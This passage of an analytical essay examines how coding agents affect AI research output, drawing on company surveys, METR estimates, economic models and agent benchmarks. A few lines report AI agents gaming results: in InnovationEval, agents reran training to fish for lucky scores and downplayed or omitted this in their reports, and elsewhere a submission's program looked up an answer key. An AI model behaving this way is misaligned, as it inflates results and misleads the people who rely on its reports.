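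In the last part of the study, all the students had to add features to their own pages with help only from the chatbot. Those who had used the agent scored slightly higher, but they started from better code. Adjusted for the quality of that code, their scores were lower than the other students' scores.

These results do not compare using an agent with working entirely without AI, and some of the questions tested memory more than understanding. The students who had used the agent did not do clearly worse on questions about how the page would behave if the code changed, which may be the kind of understanding a researcher needs most. Those who pasted in whole instructions or accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. Working that way may have reduced their understanding, or students who cared less may have been more likely to work that way.

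The agent also let weaker programmers build pages as good as those of stronger programmers, whereas better programmers built better pages with the chatbot. But the weaker programmers who used the agent understood the code less well than the stronger ones did. An agent can therefore let people run experiments that used to be beyond them without giving them the knowledge to check the results.

Many mistakes in a game are visible on the screen, but a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to replace ReLU with SwiGLU in a language model, and the agent does not adjust the layer widths to offset SwiGLU's extra parameters. The program runs without errors, but the SwiGLU model may reach a lower loss just because it is larger. A researcher who wrote the layer would probably know that it had more parameters, but one who accepted the agent's edits without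 reading them might publish the difference as an advantage of SwiGLU.

The trial in which participants choose their own experiments could also test for this. The organizers could plant an error in everyone's starting code, such as including some of the test text in the training data, and count how many people in each group find it before reporting a result.

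## Coding agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The most direct evidence that coding agents widen the range of research comes from a survey, because there is no trial in which researchers choose their own experiments. In August 2025, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how much of the work they did with its AI model, Claude, would not have happened otherwise. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an average answer of 27 percent.

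### Work that would not have happened otherwise

The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, defines such work as work "no one would have done" without Claude. One engineer who normally wrote server code built a complex user interface with Claude's help and admitted to being unable to do it alone. Under this strict definition, the interface still would not count if a colleague would have built it anyway.

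Respondents chose one of five bands, with no separate option for zero: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, someone who did no new work counted as 10 percent, and the true average could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent even if every answer was correct. Respondents also said that Claude was involved in 59 percent of their work, so the new work would make up about 16 percent of everything they did if heavy and light users of Claude gave similar answers.

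The new work included larger versions of existing projects, interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. About 8.6 percent of the tasks were fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave alone. Most of this work is not research, though a script that removes a daily annoyance may save time on later experiments.

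Better evidence about research comes from Anthropic's pretraining team, where building new features made up 54.6 percent of Claude Code use. Much of that work was running extra experiments. Another researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to the same problem at once. Neither example shows how many experiments differed in more than their settings.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence. The questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, and everyone who answered worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. About half had responded to a general invitation, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how fast they had worked, and judging what would have happened without Claude is harder still. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk,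 partly because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The exact figure of 27 percent therefore means little, but the kinds of work people named are believable. Like the newly feasible ideas in the twelve-idea example, this work was probably worth less than what people were already doing.

### Eight times as much code

The survey covered people using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now old models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024, and that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the new code. Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

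In a March 2026 poll, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they estimated they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate excludes work they took on only because of AI. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat smaller.

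*When AI builds itself* also describes work that would probably not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to do that, so the estimate is a poor measure of what the fixes were worth.

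The extra work has created new bottlenecks. People could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Weitzman described this kind of limit.

Better choices about what to try next would ease that limit. To test whether Claude could help with these choices, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn while working with Claude. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. For Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51 percent.

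The test favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice could therefore easily do worse. The advice may still be useful as a second opinion when a project is stuck.

### How much research does Claude lead?

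In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, which tracks how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how the first of these measurements works.

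Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each kind of task was, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

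By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Such a rapid rise is probably real, though a Claude model that rates Claude's work may be too generous. The bigger problem is that the percentage does not separate tasks Claude took over from people from tasks that nobody would have done before. Suppose people lead all 100 of a team's monthly tasks. If Claude takes over 26, its share is 26 percent, and the team still does the same work. If people keep leading all 100 and Claude leads 35 extra tasks, its share is also 26 percent.

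### More experiments and more GPUs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026, and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The count does not show whether the experiments became more varied.

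It is also unclear how much of the increase came from agents, because OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period. Suppose a researcher has 40 working hours and 100 GPU-hours a week, and each experiment takes 4 hours of work and 10 GPU-hours. The researcher can run ten experiments. An agent that halves the work leaves enough time for twenty, but there are still only enough GPU-hours for ten. Doubling the GPU-hours without the agent also leaves the total at ten, because the researcher has no time for more. With both changes, the researcher can run twenty, and the ten extra experiments can't sensibly be divided between the agent and the added GPU-hours.

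A shift in GPU use at OpenAI suggests that the supply of GPUs limited how many experiments researchers could run. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of this class fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers apparently had other experiments they could run as soon as GPUs became free. If there had been plenty of spare GPUs, they could have run those experiments already.

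Until June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people in OpenAI's research organization worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The typical researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users over $7,000.

These 24.8 agent-hours per human workday are the combined time of agents running in parallel, and an hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour in which an agent finds a serious bug. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure doesn't mean that research output rose 3.1-fold.

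OpenAI sorted the agents' output by stage of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output of every kind had increased, with notable growth in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

That share partly reflects OpenAI's choice to count tokens. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half the cases.

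Agents have reduced the human time needed to get an experiment running. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Deciding which experiments to run still takes people's time, and it becomes more of a bottleneck as the other steps get faster.

### From lines of code to research output

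Kwa (2026) uses a simple economic model to estimate how much research increases when code output increases eightfold, since the two do not necessarily grow in proportion. The conclusion is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, reading and discussing results. The model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that requires more than one input:

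research output = *Cᵃ* × *N*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *a* at 0.5, so research output is the product of the square roots of *C* and *N*.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on each kind of work and produced 20 units of each. Research output was √20 × √20 = 20. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the researcher produces 160 units of code in the same 20 hours, and research output rises to √160 × √20 ≈ 56.6, an increase by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. This is much smaller than eight because extra code becomes less useful when the researcher has no more time to think about what to do with it.

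The uplift depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and Kwa is very uncertain about that share. If it was only 30 percent, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes a fixed degree of substitution, which is how well more code can make up for less of the other work. Kwa tried a more general formula in which this can vary. The table shows its results when code output rises eightfold and researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

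| How well code substitutes for other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have little use for more of it and shift their time to other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

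In the most extreme case, every piece of research would need fixed amounts of code and other work. Even instant coding would then free only half the week, and researchers could at most double their output of both. They would have no reason to write eight times as much code, so the data rule this case out if the new code is as useful as the old.

### Wordy code and Cadillac tasks

That condition is the weakest part of the argument, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Kwa checked this with data from METR's first trial, in which ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added about 1.8 times as many lines when allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.6. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and the uplift falls to 2.1.

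Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Wordiness could explain this later growth only if new models wrote much longer code than the models just before them, and Kwa has seen little sign of that.

The new code may also have little value. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take up only because AI has made it quick. These tasks produce as many lines of code as important work does. Suppose a researcher used to write 100 useful lines a day and now writes 800, of which 500 are for dashboards and scripts worth a tenth as much per line. The 800 lines are worth 350 of the old ones, so the uplift is √3.5, or about 1.9.

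If people spend their time sensibly, there is a lower bound on the value of such code. Someone who spends an hour building a dashboard with AI presumably gets at least as much from it as from an hour of coding an important experiment by hand. If AI makes the dashboard 25 times as fast to build, that hour replaces 25 hours of hand-coding, so each hour replaced is worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour spent coding the experiment. This still allows for nearly useless code, and the assumption may be wrong, since people may build dashboards with AI simply because it is fun.

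Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, thinks that Kwa gives these objections too little weight. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. In the Cobb-Douglas model, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. Some of the code also goes into Anthropic's products rather than research.

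AI probably also speeds up some kinds of code much more than others. In another version of the model, Kwa assumes that if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code only three times as fast. Combined with the correction for wordiness, this gives an uplift of around 2. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with 2.5 as the best guess. The objections are strong enough that 1.6 is also plausible.

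Anthropic could narrow this range with its own data. It could measure the wordiness of human and AI code by having a model remove as many lines as possible from samples of each without changing what the programs do. Records of how researchers divide their time would help reduce the other main uncertainty.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research needs GPUs as well as labour, so even a reliable estimate of how much faster researchers work would not show how much faster research advances. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of progress is proportional to the speed of labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 3.5.

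Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement higher, guessing that labour would have to become about five times as fast. It criticizes Anthropic for suggesting that the necessary uplift was roughly ten times what the company had observed, which would mean a factor of about 40. Because estimates range from 3.5 to 40, productivity figures for individual researchers are a poor guide to overall progress.

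To measure progress more directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on AI use, staffing, computing power and the abilities of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the index measures only what finished models can do, it cannot show whether researchers tried a wider range of ideas or ran the same kinds of experiments faster.

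Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. After also considering the other evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

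Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration in public data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's released models could also fit steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress went from a speed of 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution the speed would be 1.18, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This figure understates the total benefit of AI, because Anthropic's staff were already using it during the earlier period. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

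*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. METR's assessment is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of AI than OpenAI's count of experiments, which greater computing power could also explain.

However, readers have to take much of it on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might not settle the matter, but it would let other researchers test the guess of 80 percent.

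Redaction also affected what Anthropic told the public about its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In August 2026 the company stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of that research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

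## Agents that run experiments on their own

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people set research priorities and agents do much of the work. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small free program that leaves more to the agent. A person describes a direction to explore, and the agent picks, runs and judges one experiment after another without help.

### A hundred experiments overnight

The agent may edit only one file, a script that builds and trains a small language model. It changes something in the script, such as the optimizer or the model's design, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. It then tries the next idea. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha gives the pace as twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

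The score is the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. Suppose one model splits a passage of 100 bytes into 25 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and another splits it into 20 longer tokens with an average loss of 3.6. The second model's loss per token is higher, but its total loss is lower, at 72 compared with 75. Dividing each total by 0.693 to convert it to bits, and then by 100 bytes, gives 1.04 bits per byte for the second model and 1.08 for the first.

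Autoresearch requires almost no human time per trial. At about $3 per H100-hour, the price Karpathy paid in January 2026, a five-minute trial costs 25 cents and a night of trials costs $25, plus the cost of running the agent's own AI model. Nobody has to write code or wait for results, though someone still has to interpret them in the morning.

The loop needs trials that can be scored quickly. If each trial took a day, a hundred would take over three months. The website Garry's List calls the fixed five minutes the "quiet genius" of the design, because every change gets the same time and the same test. But the limit favours some ideas over others. A component without a fast kernel gets through fewer training steps in five minutes, and one that improves slowly at first, like xIELU, might not catch up in time. The agent also tunes the script for one particular GPU, so its improvements may not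 carry over to another.

The score also has to be trustworthy, because the loop acts on it without human review. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes in a night, none of which makes a difference, so the score varies only at random. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Adding up these chances shows that the agent would keep about four useless changes.

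Mentat's *autoresearch* describes a run of about two days in which the agent made hundreds of edits to a toy language model and kept about twenty, including small design changes and a corrected optimizer setting. The result beat a version Karpathy had been tuning by hand. By the same calculation, two days of useless changes would leave only about six, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all twenty. But each real improvement sets a new score to beat and restarts the count of lucky changes, so several of the twenty could still be luck. Repeating each apparent improvement before keeping it would catch most of the lucky ones.

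### Goals that somebody else has set

Anthropic uses a similar loop to test each new Claude model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the original program was, and code already tuned by experts would leave less to gain. But the test stayed the same, so the improvement from 3 to 52 reflects better agents.

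Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model reaches 80 percent after training on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70 percent with only the weak model's supervision has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. In the example, that would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and recovered 97 percent of the gap, which would bring it to 79.4 percent. They ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers each worked a normal week, they put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as many hours.

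The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments often have this problem, and a long search against a single score may make it worse by finding methods that suit only the setting where the agents tested them.

### Eighteen models on the optimizer track

The most detailed public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. One of its tracks counts training steps instead of minutes, and contestants there mainly improve the optimizer and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a report by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how the company first ran two agents on this track for two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took some 14,000 GPU-hours. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps, the best human result, to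 2,930, an improvement of only 2 percent.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a larger experiment with 18 models and 153 attempts, each of which could include hundreds of training runs. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human entry by then needed only 2,600, but the agents had no internet access and so could not copy it. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be low enough that a method exactly at the target would pass by luck only about once in a thousand claims.

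| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The ranking is only approximate. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued only the most promising one, so the models ran for different lengths of time. After 24 hours, two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, which is more than Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too large to be explained by this variation between attempts.

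The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in their experimental habits. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the weaker ones often rejected them after a single run or when a bug in their own code had caused the failure. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalization method this way. The stronger models tested borderline results with three seeds and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each hurt results alone but helped together.

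Retesting rejected ideas in pairs can reveal combinations that tests of separate components miss. People rarely have the patience to do this, but here an agent did it unprompted. Still, none of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was due to a limit of the models or to the contest, in which small adjustments bring quick gains.

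If 18 models converge on the same ideas, running more of them mostly adds repetition. Removing internet access seemed to make the agents slightly more creative, possibly because earlier agents had focused too much on existing entries.

### Rediscovering a method the agents had never seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests directly whether agents can find a new method. In its first task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the further training a language model receives after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had internet access, and the SDPO paper was too new to be in their training data.

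Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed down training. In about the same training time, the legitimate part of the technique achieved only 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. An agent that does this in an autoresearch loop would fill the record with false improvements. A person would then have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

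The models scored low partly because they lacked ideas and partly because they implemented good ideas badly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably encountered SDPO in training but still failed to match it. Astra got the best score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. Grok 4.5 had a good idea in its lost normalization method, but implemented it badly.

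The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because SDPO is a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and many human ideas don't. A typical research group with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing as good. InnovationEval has so far reported on only one method, so it cannot show how often agents would succeed with others.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

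### 936 agents with their own journal

Both of those tests gave agents a question that people had already answered. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for sharing and discussing research papers, led a twelve-week study that gave agents more freedom. According to Maier, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open-weight language models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents reviewed each other's work and founded a journal.

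Agents checked numbers well when they could run the code. Those that recalculated headline findings from the saved output reproduced every claim they tested. One editor agent read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each, including a program that looked up the answer key. Reviewer agents that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, apparently because those versions mentioned the weakness.

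Agents can still draw wrong conclusions from correct numbers. Another editor turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. With three random seeds, a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance, so this mistake could lead other agents to abandon a good idea.

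Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues had two Gemini models compare 202 of the agents' studies with similar human papers, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty. These scores deserve little weight because, in a separate check, all 21 text-only AI judges the researchers tested mishandled text whose words had been scrambled.

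A closer comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted at major conferences covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Conferences select papers for novelty, while the agent studies included failures and gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Unpublished human projects would presumably score well below 90 percent too. But selection probably does not explain the whole difference, because most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a small test the agents had built themselves, without attempting a solution.

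The study also suggests why adding agents may not add much variety. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents from the same model family shared blind spots. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring others. A public leaderboard could easily have the same effect.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

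*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research separately and found a more favourable result. Its eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The tested model then interprets the result and plans the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU-hours or five days have passed.

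Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, also attempted the tasks. They used the same coding agent under the same limits but could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it would typically match an expert's 40 GPU-hours of experiments in about 17. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Many experiments that are not worth a week of an expert's time would be worth $282, so people with suitable problems could run experiments they would otherwise skip.

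The experts were still more careful about noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. By contrast, Fable 5 retested carefully in the speedrun, where the rules warned agents about noise and required them to train eight times to claim a record. Careful instructions may therefore prevent some of the false discoveries in a loop like autoresearch.

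Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a given score, has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal's tasks also give clear, quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model was not told how its work would be scored and could not see any scores. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the harder versions. But Claude Opus 4.5's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, which makes it more plausible that these agents depend heavily on good feedback.

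### A new approach can start out worse

To see whether the models produced new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the final solutions. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe with better settings, "composed" ones combined existing components, and "modified" ones changed the structure of a component. "Invented" ones had to contain a component that did not exist in the literature, and none of the 540 fit this category. A search through about 1,600 individual experiments from the most efficient attempts found no invented components either.

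The human experts did not invent new methods either. They tuned existing methods in 20 percent of their solutions, combined them in 72 percent and modified them in 8 percent. So Opus 5.5 beat people who were also recombining and adjusting known methods, which is a sensible approach with 40 GPU-hours. The models' more efficient attempts relied less on tuning and more on recombination. Better agents seem to widen the range of combinations people can test, even if they rarely add new components.

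This explains how an agent can beat experts in TasteVal and fail in InnovationEval. Suppose a researcher can improve a familiar approach or develop a new one, with these losses along the way:

| | First trial | After 10 trials | After 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar approach | 3.30 | 3.24 | 3.22 |
| New approach | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.15 |

An agent that chooses its trials well might bring the familiar approach down to 3.22 in 13 trials instead of 30, making it 2.3 times as efficient. It could do this without ever considering the new approach. If the agent did try the new approach, a loop that keeps only improvements would discard it after the first trial, because 3.36 is worse than 3.30. TasteVal mostly measures how soon a researcher reaches 3.22, and InnovationEval measures whether an agent can reach 3.15.

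Other differences between the two tests could explain part of the gap. TasteVal provides a reliable coding agent, while InnovationEval leaves every step to the agent under test, and InnovationEval's results show that implementation was part of the difficulty. The sets of models they tested also differed. Giving human experts the InnovationEval task with 3,000 GPU-hours would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

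A loop could give new approaches a better chance by reserving part of its budget for them, say ten trials each before comparing them with the old approach. In the example, ten trials would not be enough, because the new approach is still behind at that point. Someone has to judge that a method with a worse score deserves more work, and neither a five-minute score nor TasteVal's measure of efficiency rewards that judgement until the new method beats the old one.

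Agents have found new results in mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer exactly. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own research directions and obtained new results on five problems. One result was a set of new ways to arrange 604 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere. The agents also proved theorems that explain how some of their constructions work. The validity of such an arrangement doesn't depend on a random seed, so noise can't hide a promising idea as it can in a short training run. The shortage of new methods in machine learning may therefore be partly due to slow, noisy experiments as well as to the agents themselves.

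## Whether the gains compound

An agent can speed up later research without inventing a new method. A faster kernel reduces the compute time of every experiment that uses it, and some of those experiments may lead to still better tools. The gains compound if each one speeds up the development of the next. Otherwise, a better tool increases the number of experiments only once.

Automatic differentiation looks mostly like a one-off gain, because the work of deriving gradients by hand can only be removed once. A tool can also improve every year without its gains compounding. If NVIDIA's engineers make a library 10 percent faster each year, and would have done so whatever experiments its users ran, the growth comes from NVIDIA's spending on engineers rather than from those experiments.

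### Three relations in a loop

For the gains to compound, three relations have to hold:

1. Better tools make experiments cheaper.
2. Cheaper experiments lead to more trials.
3. More trials lead to better tools.

Better tools won't make experiments much easier to run if they improve only a step that already takes little time or compute. Easier experiments won't lead to more trials if something else limits the number, such as a shortage of GPUs or of ideas worth testing. More trials won't lead to better tools if the extra trials produce no useful results, or if researchers use them all to improve models.

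Growth can slow even when all three hold, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose it takes 1,000 trials and 12 months to make a tool twice as good. The better tool halves the cost of an experiment, so researchers run twice as many trials a month. The next doubling will still take longer than 12 months if it needs more than 2,000 trials.

| Trials needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
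|---|---|---|---|
| The same number every time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as many as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Four times as many as the last | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Growth stays steady only if the number of trials rises at least as fast as the number needed for further gains. That number can be very large on mature problems. Prime Intellect's agents did about 10,000 training runs to lower the speedrun's optimizer record by 2 percent.

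### The limit set by untouched costs

Suppose human time and computing each make up half the cost of an experiment. If a tool makes human time *s* times cheaper and does nothing about computing, the same budget pays for this many times as many experiments:

1 / (0.5/*s* + 0.5)

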